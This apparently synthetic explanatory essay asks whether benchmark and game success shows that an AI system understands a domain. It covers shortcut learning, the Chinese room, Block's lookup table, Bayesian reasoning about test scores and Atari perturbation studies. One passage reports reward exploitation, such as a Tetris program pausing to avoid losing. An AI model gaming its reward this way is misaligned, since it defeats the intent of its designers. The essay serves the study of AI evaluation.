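# Is success at a game or language task evidence that an AI system understands the domain?

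## What would it mean for a game-playing agent or a language model to understand something?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems play Atari video games, chess and Go at or above human level. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pass professional exams and solve open research problems. Philosophers have long debated whether such success shows that a system understands the game or the subject, and AI researchers debate it today. They disagree partly about the evidence, because a system can reach right answers by a method that has little to do with the subject. They also disagree about what "understand" means. Philosophers use the word in several senses, and in at least one of them no test score could show whether a system understands.

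BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came close to the human score on a test called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives an argument and two statements, and the system has to choose the statement that fits. In one item, which appears in Mitchell and Krakauer's *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), the argument is that felons should have the vote, and that stealing a car at 17 should not deprive a person of full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Niven and Kao found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer whatever the argument was about. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe how Niven and Kao then added negated versions of the items, so that these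 words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's score fell to chance. It had learned a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the training and test cases but relies on a cue that someone could remove without changing the task.

### How these systems learn, and what a test measures

Many of the best-known game-playing agents learn by deep reinforcement learning (deep RL). At each step a neural network takes in an observation, such as the pixels on a screen or the stones on a board, and puts out an action. The game returns a new observation and a number, the reward: points in an Atari game, a win or a loss at the end of a game of Go. The first actions are close to random. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix what it computes, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that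 maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training typically pushes up the expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula mentions balls, walls or captured stones. An agent may come to represent such things because doing so raises the reward, but a cruder rule that earned as much would count as equally good.

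A language model is first trained on text. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott explains that a good model of English gives "salt and pepper" a higher probability than "salt and computer". In the usual design, the network takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (BERT is a variant that fills in hidden words inside a sentence.) Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and they train reasoning models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, with rewards for replies that people prefer or for answers that a program can check.

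Developers commonly test a system on cases that they held back from training but drew from the same source, or "distribution". Such a test can expose a system that has only memorised its training cases. It is much worse at showing which rule the system uses, because an accidental cue in the training cases will appear about as often in the test cases. This is why the original test didn't reveal BERT's reliance on cue words. The check on game-playing agents is often even weaker, since they are usually tested on more play in the same game.

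Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Sceptics about language models tend to stress that good performance can overstate competence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that performance can also understate competence, since people who know a grammar well still garble sentences when memory or attention runs short, and a language model's errors might also hide an ability it has.

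Some researchers therefore look inside the network. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property, such as the contents of a board square, from the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, made to see whether the output changes as expected. Probes alone can mislead because they can detect information that the network doesn't use. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, a good enough instrument could work out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

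### Seeing connections and handling new cases

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, while knowing almost nothing else about rain. Understanding seems to take more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many philosophers agree that understanding involves grasping connections, but disagree about where those connections lie. For Jonathan Kvanvig, they are explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information about a subject. For Stephen Grimm, they are relations of dependence in the world, with causation as the main example. Grimm's *The Value of Understanding* (2011) traces the idea back to the Greek word *episteme*, which on some scholars' reading meant seeing how the parts of the world fit together. The two views are nearly equivalent for a board game, because the rules determine what depends on what.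 They can differ for a language model, which might produce true and well-connected statements about engines when, on Grimm's view, we would still need further evidence that it understands engines.

Grimm's view also suggests what that proof would look like, since on this view grasping a structure properly means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will, or won't, change the others. Suppose a chess player accepts that a knight cannot move because it shields the king from a rook. If the player grasps the dependence and hasn't just memorised the fact, the player can also say that the knight can move once the king is out of the rook's line.

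Other philosophers treat the ability itself as central to understanding. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt hold that people who grasp how things connect can apply their understanding to new cases and draw new inferences. The encyclopedia's example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine he has never seen. Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control". In her example, someone accepts on another's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. That person lacks the ability to work with the relation and infer other things from it. A language model has been trained on an enormous number of sentences containing "because", so producing another is weak evidence of control in Hills's sense.

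Some philosophers doubt that these abilities are unique to understanding. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. On her view, you know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". But neither denies that understanding comes with abilities, so the dispute matters less for testing whether a system understands than for the theory of knowledge.

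De Regt also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which he takes to be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. So a system could understand something in this sense without having an "aha" experience, and a fluent explanation would be only weak evidence that it did.

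Behaviour can be good evidence of this kind of understanding if the tests include new and altered cases, but it falls short of proof. Any test is finite, so a machine could pass without understanding anything by looking up every answer in a vast stored table, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block.

### Meaning and the world outside the text

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used a more demanding sense of understanding. His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man is served a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could fill such gaps too, and some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the stories.

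Searle imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He doesn't know that this is what they are, but by following the rules he passes back symbols that serve as answers, and they match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he is running the right program for Chinese and still doesn't understand it.

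The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including its rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do every step in his head, so that he was the whole system, and still not know the Chinese for "hamburger". A subtler reply accepts this but suggests that running the program might create a second mind, distinct from Searle's, in the way that one computer can run several video-game characters. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then not be evidence about what the other mind understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that Searle never adequately answered this reply. This does seem to be the argument's weak point, because it moves from the premise that Searle doesn't understand Chinese to the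 conclusion that nothing in the room does.

No score could settle who is right, because Searle grants perfect behaviour from the outset. Looking inside the computer would not settle it either. When critics proposed a program that copied a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and still denied that the system understood Chinese. Evidence about which physical processes produce a mind could bear on his view instead. He later tied understanding to consciousness, but according to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support that step.

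Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can use it to convey. To understand $e$ is to recover $i$. They argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, because a text contains only the expressions, and what people convey is mostly about things outside language. They illustrate this argument with their octopus thought experiment, which is often mentioned alongside the Chinese room but supports a different claim.

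In their story, two English speakers on separate islands chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the line and impersonates one of them. It gets by in small talk. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only offer stock praise, since it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. When she faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

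Searle grants perfect performance, whereas Bender and Koller predict that performance will break down under "a sufficiently sensitive test", which evidence can help confirm or refute. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and one reply advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they thought was beyond any pure language model. That forecast was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3, published the same year as their paper and trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers. The result doesn't refute their definition of meaning, but the definition is harder to apply to current models. Bender and Koller allow that photographs paired with text, or unit tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, would supply some of the missing link to the world. Many recent models have been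 trained on images, and many have been rewarded in training for code that runs. Their argument did not cover such models, and how much of this link is enough remains an open question.

### Attributing understanding because it predicts

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, object that Searle's thought experiment relies on "real" understanding without explaining it. If a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the rule-follower in the room, nobody outside would notice. We are in the same position with other people, because we never observe their understanding directly. Van Dijk and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we credit others with beliefs and desires because this lets us predict their behaviour without knowing about their neurons. If we see a woman running towards a bus stop and suppose that she wants to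 catch the bus, we can predict that she'll wave at the driver. Supposing that a language model has confused one thing with another can similarly help a user work out how to reword a request. For landing a rover on Mars, physics works better and talk of beliefs adds nothing.

Searle responded to a version of this argument. He agreed that people say a door "knows" when to open, but thought that such talk proved nothing. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand, he replied that the question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He and the pragmatists seem to disagree mainly about what we are attributing, which an experiment couldn't resolve.

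On the pragmatic view, behaviour settles the question almost by definition, but attributing understanding to a system may predict its behaviour only in a limited range of cases. Crediting BERT with a grasp of arguments would have predicted its answers well on the original test and badly on the altered one, so anyone who wants the attribution to be useful needs the altered cases as well. Van Dijk and colleagues also accept that scientists may have grounds to withhold the attribution where users need not, since a scientific account has to fit with other theories, including those that tie mental states to brain activity.

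### Two camps, and a sense that evidence can bear on

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a field split into two camps. One holds that large language models truly understand language, though not yet at a human level, and some of its members expect larger networks and more data to close the gap. The other holds that the models have learned the form of language without its meaning. In this camp's view, a model has no body and so doesn't know, for instance, what a tickle is. Some in this camp compare the models to libraries or encyclopedias, and attribute the impression that they understand to people's habit of seeing a mind behind any humanlike text. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The statement was about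 what is possible in principle, so we can't infer from the responses what the researchers thought of the models that existed then.

Mitchell and Krakauer also raise the possibility that the models have no concepts like ours, but that their huge stores of correlations do everything concepts do for us. This doesn't fit comfortably with either camp's view, and if it were true, it's unclear whether "shortcut" would still be the right word for using those correlations.

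The camps had moved a little by March 2025, when Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender called machine understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, while Bubeck called understanding a continuum. But they agreed that a benchmark score is not proof of understanding. Bubeck thought that one has to question a system and see how deep it can go.

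Trott gives a good reason to choose a sense of "understand" that such questioning can inform. If we take it as an axiom that language models cannot understand, then any test a model passes is automatically a bad test, and there is nothing left to find out. We can still demand criteria for understanding without adopting that axiom. Someone might hold, for example, that understanding a story requires an internal model of the situation it describes, and then check whether a language model has one.

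From here on, "understanding" means a grasp of how the parts of a domain depend on one another, shown by correct use in new and altered cases. This definition takes its account of what is grasped from Kvanvig and Grimm, and its account of how understanding is shown from Hills and de Regt. If Searle is right, a system could fully meet this standard and still understand nothing in his sense. What happens inside the system is still relevant. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accounts based on ability from accounts based on internal models, and notes that a machine might satisfy the former and fail the latter. Since no list of test cases is complete, evidence about what a network represents can help predict how it will do on untried cases. The standard also allows for degrees, as does the three-tier account that Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose in *Mechanistic Indicators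 of Understanding in Large Language Models*. For example, a chess program might handle every altered position with a pinned knight but go wrong in the endgame.

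## When does a high score support the claim that a system understands?

People who take a chess rating or an exam score as a sign of understanding rely on an argument that they rarely write out:

1. The system scored highly on a test of the domain.
2. Any system that scores highly on that test understands the domain.
3. So the system understands the domain.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a version of the argument that philosophers have debated for decades. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This version replaces step 2 with the premise that anything that replies sensibly is intelligent.

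BERT is a counterexample to step 2, since it did nearly as well as people on the argument test by relying on words such as "not". But it doesn't rule out the weaker argument that understanding may be the best explanation of a high score, even if it isn't the only possible one. James Moor defended the Turing test in roughly this way in the 1970s. A critic named Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was just following a computational procedure. Shieber finds it hard to see how anyone could rank such explanations without first assuming whether the machine understands. But people who disagree about whether a system understands can often agree on what it would score if it did, and on what it would score if it were following a particular cue. Those two predictions are enough to work out how much the score should count as evidence.

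### What a score does to the odds

Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the system understands the domain, $K$ the hypothesis that it uses a certain shortcut, and $S$ the high score. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(K\mid S)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(K)}\times\frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid K)}$$

The left side gives the odds of understanding against the shortcut after the score is known. These equal the prior odds multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. So a high score favours understanding only to the extent that it is more probable given understanding than given the shortcut. If the score is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how high the score is.

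Suppose a new model takes BERT's argument test. Beforehand, we think there is a 20% chance that it grasps the arguments and an 80% chance that it follows cue words, and for now we ignore other possibilities. It passes the original test, and then it passes the altered test that BERT failed. With invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Test passed | Chance of a pass if it grasps arguments | Chance of a pass if it follows cue words | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it grasps arguments |
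|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Original test | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Altered test | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 96% |

Passing the original test barely changes the odds that a model understands, because a model that follows cue words would very probably pass as well. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, since a model that passed once by following cue words would almost certainly pass again. Passing the altered test multiplies the odds by 90.

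A sceptic who started at 1% would end up at about 49% after the same two results. Someone who took it as an axiom that language models cannot understand would start at zero and stay there, because multiplying zero by 90 gives zero.

### Clever Hans

The best historical model of the altered test comes from work on a horse named Hans, who was drawing crowds in Berlin in 1904. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his forefoot. He seemed able to add, read, work with dates and recognise musical notes. Carl Stumpf, a philosopher and psychologist, assembled a panel of 13 experts, and according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, they found no trickery. They seem to have been right that von Osten wasn't cheating. But Hans's successes were weak evidence that he could add, because his questioners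 usually knew the answers.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For one card with an 8 on it, Hans tapped 14 when nobody else knew the number, then tapped 8 once his owner, von Osten, knew it.

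To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. Pfungst repeated each trial immediately with questioners who knew the answer, and Hans got 29 out of 31. This is a good control because the sums were equally hard in both conditions and the horse had no time to get tired or bored. A horse that could add would have done about as well in one condition as in the other.

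Pfungst then looked for the cue. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans got 2 out of 35 answers right (6%) when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% right when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. Pfungst eventually found that questioners were signalling to Hans without knowing it. They bent forward very slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upwards, and he stopped.

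Earlier attempts to hide the questioner had been flawed. Von Osten first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could answer correctly in blinders. In another series, Pfungst asked for the days of the week of various dates, and Hans got 4 out of 14 right. The horse's keeper was standing by and knew those four answers. A control that lets some of the cue through makes a horse that relies on the cue more likely to pass, and so moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

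### Block's machine and the size of its table

Pfungst could settle the matter because Hans failed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a system might pass every test anyone could devise and still have no intelligence at all. He imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up.

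The list would be enormous but finite, because there are only so many strings someone can type in an hour. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, including remarks that no judge ever makes. Yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a person thought of every clever thing it prints. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games are brilliant but aren't evidence of how well he plays.

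If Block is right, behaviour doesn't entail understanding, even when we count what the system would do as well as what it has done. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the inference that a system isn't intelligent because it uses a table. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert that program, step by step, into a giant table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, and that anyone who credits the program with intelligence should credit the table too. The argument shows that we can't simply assume the table is mindless, but it seems less convincing if understanding is a grasp of connections. Each reply in the table is stored separately, so someone could change a reply about knights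 in one conversation without changing any other conversation about knights.

A more common objection is that the table could never exist. Block roughly estimated that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. That is a fair answer if the question is whether behaviour *entails* understanding, but what can be built matters a great deal when we ask what a real system's success is evidence of.

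Shieber calculated how long a real table could last. He puts the information in spoken English at about 5 bits per word, or $\beta \approx 16.7$ bits per second at 200 words a minute, so the number of possible conversations doubles roughly every 0.06 seconds. A table with $N$ bits of storage runs out after about

$$t=\frac{\log_2 N}{\beta}$$

seconds. In calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he generously treats the whole universe as a memory with one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume. That gives about $10^{184}$ bits, which would last 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add just over half a second. A ball of storage a mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

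These figures assume that the programmers don't know what the judge will ask, since a table of replies to a known list of questions could be small. Shieber's 2007 paper therefore has the judge draw conversations at random. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles at least three quarters of a random sample is at most about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100, and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for a sample of 1,000. So a system that does well across a wide range of unforeseen questions is not just looking up whole answers. A published exam with a few hundred fixed questions can't rule out lookup in this way, because a model's training text may include the answers.

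### Shortcuts that fit in a few lines

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from the size argument. They argue that if a small, efficient program could pass the Turing test, we could explain its success only by supposing that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Scott Aaronson reports this view in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) without endorsing it.

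Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* supports a similar conclusion with a simpler version of Searle's room. The man inside cannot add, but people hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and he has to return the sums. A book with every answer would need $10^{200}$ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at only about $10^{100}$. A pamphlet would be enough, though, if it contained a table for adding single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that a man who memorised the pamphlet would really be adding, whether or not he knew it. Since a full table of answers would not fit in the universe, he concludes, the man must take the numbers apart and build the answer from the pieces, and any general procedure for doing that is a form of addition.

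This is persuasive for sums largely because the man has to get every digit right. If people outside asked only whether the total was odd or even, he could look at the last digit of each number, count the odd ones, and be right about all $10^{200}$ lists. He would need no large table, and he wouldn't be adding. So even when there are too many possible questions for a system to use a list of answers, it could still be using a short rule that happens to fit the questions.

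Short rules can also imitate conversation. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched for key words and printed a stock response, so a remark about a frightened father might get "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they probed it, and Levesque grants that such tricks work only when the conversation is restricted. Block thought that a table of modest size combined with such tricks might do as well as most people in a long Turing test, given how often people lose track of a conversation. Nobody has shown how far such tricks can go. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass without being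 intelligent.

The distinction between a table and a short rule also matters for language models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a deflationary view on which these models approximate Block's machine, using shallow word statistics to make up for the entries they lack. They cite "grokking" as evidence against this view. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, seems to make no progress for a long time, and then abruptly begins to get new cases right. Measures of the network's complexity usually fall at the same time, as if a compact rule had replaced the stored examples. This is good evidence against pure lookup in those networks, but it doesn't by itself show whether a compact rule is the one people had in mind.

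### Why fresh cases from the same source don't help

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of how networks come to rely on such rules. It groups the rules a network might learn by the cases they get right. Some rules get the training cases right but fail on new cases from the same source, because they fit accidents of the training examples. This is called overfitting. Shortcuts get both the training cases and new cases from the same source right, but fail on cases from a different source. The intended solution works on all three.

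"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

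A held-out test from the same source could not have exposed this shortcut. If the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases from that source, a test of $n$ cases should contain about $\varepsilon n$ disagreements. For the stars and moons $\varepsilon$ is zero, so even a million more test pictures would not reveal the shortcut. In photographs $\varepsilon$ can be small but above zero. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. If one cow photograph in a thousand showed a beach, a network that relied entirely on grass would lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on cow photographs, and few people would notice.

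Practical cases can be harder to spot. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more of it than others. Reinforcement learning has no separate answer key, but an agent can exploit the reward in a similar way. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game, and agents trained on the Atari game Pong have learned to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

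Apart from the Pong agents, these examples come from 2020 or earlier, and they don't show how often current models use shortcuts. They do give some reason to take shortcuts seriously before seeing any test results. Geirhos and colleagues note that common training methods favour simple functions, and that a widely used training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Adapting a maxim that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903, they also advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This is sensible advice when the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The maxim no longer applies once a system has passed a test that the shortcut would fail, because the shortcut then doesn't adequately explain the result.

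Other shortcuts may still explain a high score. In the star and moon pictures the moons were also smaller, so a network could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a network uses shape, 70% that it uses location and 10% that it uses size. We then test it on pictures with the shapes moved around. A network that uses shape or size would pass with probability 0.9, and one that uses location with probability 0.01. If the network passes, the chances become about 65% for shape, 32% for size and 3% for location. Shape is still twice as probable as size, as it was before the test. Moving the shapes again won't change that ratio, but varying their sizes will.

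To do that, someone has to think of size as a possible cue. Geirhos and colleagues recommend giving the test to a system that cannot use the intended information, which can reveal a shortcut even when nobody has guessed the cue. Researchers have tried this with questions about films, using a model that never had access to the film. If such a model scores well, some shortcut exists, and its score is a rough estimate of how well a system could do without understanding. If it scores badly, a more capable model might still find a shortcut it missed.

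## Do Atari agents with high scores grasp the games?

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the first deep reinforcement learning agent to play many Atari games well from screen pixels. The network takes in four recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. According to the DQN paper, agents in complex settings must form efficient representations of what they see and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". Later agents reached superhuman scores on every game in the standard set.

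In a long game, an agent encounters many screens it never saw in training, so it has to generalise a little to play well. But a high score on the unchanged game is little evidence of what the agent would do if someone moved a wall.

Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tried such changes on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at bricks. They trained A3C, a well-known deep RL algorithm, on the standard layout and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per episode from the image alone and 11.1 when they also labelled the objects for it. The change hadn't made the game much harder to play, since their own system, which learned rules for how objects move and collide and planned with them, averaged 36 on the standard layout and 41 with the raised paddle.

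This result is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much worse A3C did than on standard Breakout, because the paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies used, and an agent that never learned the game would do badly with any paddle. Another test in the paper is less open to this objection. Hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost one, and both systems trained on random arrangements until they stopped improving. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The paper's system aimed for the good side, while A3C showed no preference.

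### A Pong agent that follows its opponent

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle to bat a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that choose moves using human-readable decision trees. These trees use named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The Pong tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

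This works because the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%, so an agent that keeps level with its opponent will also be roughly level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues think made the paddle more reliable to follow.

Ordinary deep RL agents have no tree to read, so researchers often examine them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Delfosse and colleagues tested two kinds of deep agent, one trained with DQN and the other with PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Both fell to the level of random play when the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before. The agents' importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem to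 be what a sensible player would watch.

The importance maps could not have revealed this, because they show that an object affects the network's output but not what the network uses it for. A player who watches the ball to reach it, and the opponent to see where to send it, would produce highlights on the ball and both paddles. A player who uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball might produce the same highlights, so they barely help distinguish the two.

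Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which alone might make a network play worse. Freezing the opponent is a better test because its paddle stays visible. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes a variation in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the incoming ball is. PPO agents that averaged 16 points in the normal game, on a scale from −21 to 21, averaged −12.6 in this variation. Random play scores about −20, so the agents kept some skill, but most of their apparent skill at hitting the ball depended on the opponent's movements.

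When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agents could use, the agents learned to play the game whether or not the opponent was visible. The agents could therefore learn a policy based on the ball, but the usual training did not favor it.

### Making the games easier

The frozen opponent is a perturbation test, which changes a task slightly so that a system using a shortcut should perform differently from one that grasps the task. Earlier researchers had shown that DQN agents do badly on harder versions of their games, but people often do worse on those too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore focused on simplifications, which they define as changes that don't lower people's scores. They argue that an easier version shouldn't hurt an agent that has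 grasped the game, and that a drop in its score can't be due to difficulty.

Most of the authors belong to the same Darmstadt group that found the Pong shortcut. They made more than 224 variations of over 33 games by overwriting values in each game's memory while it runs, because the source code of Atari games is proprietary. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice, and one variation lines the blocks up and holds them still. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

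They tested five deep RL algorithms: DQN, two of its descendants called C51 and i-DQN, PPO, and IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the others. They also tested several object-based agents, including the readable ones from the Pong study. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The main comparison covers 17 games and about 30 variations, with 30 episodes per game for each agent. To combine games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues used

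$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{expert}-\text{random}}$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for an expert human. They measured random play separately on the variations, since a change in the game can also change what aimless play earns.

All the agents did significantly worse on the variations, though IMPALA's average stayed above the expert human level. That is an achievement, but an agent that starts at three times the expert score can lose half of it and still be well above the expert. The readable agents lost the least, about 20% of their normalised score. Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture helps more than changing the training algorithm, but that object-based agents still don't adapt as well as people.

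To compare the agents with people, the researchers recruited participants online, aged 18 to 73. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who finished, although one passage of the paper gives 134. People's scores mostly held steady or rose on the variation. When the opponent in Pong was frozen, people's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, while PPO's fell from 18 to −15.

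### How much the drops show

Averages hide large differences between games. The group's smaller 2024 study, *HackAtari*, gives raw scores for PPO agents trained on 10 million frames and for at least three people per game. It also includes a useful control, in which new PPO agents trained on the variation itself.

| Game and change | PPO on the original | Same agents on the variation | PPO trained on the variation | People on the original | People on the variation |
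|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

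In the first five rows, agents trained on the variation did about as well as agents do on the original, so the variations are not much harder for PPO to learn. This comparison doesn't rely on people, who bring a great deal of knowledge to an Atari game. They know that cars are dangerous and that balls bounce, and many have played other video games, whereas a deep RL agent starts with random weights. For Pong, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, the third column of scores largely answers the objection that people find the variations easy only because of this knowledge.

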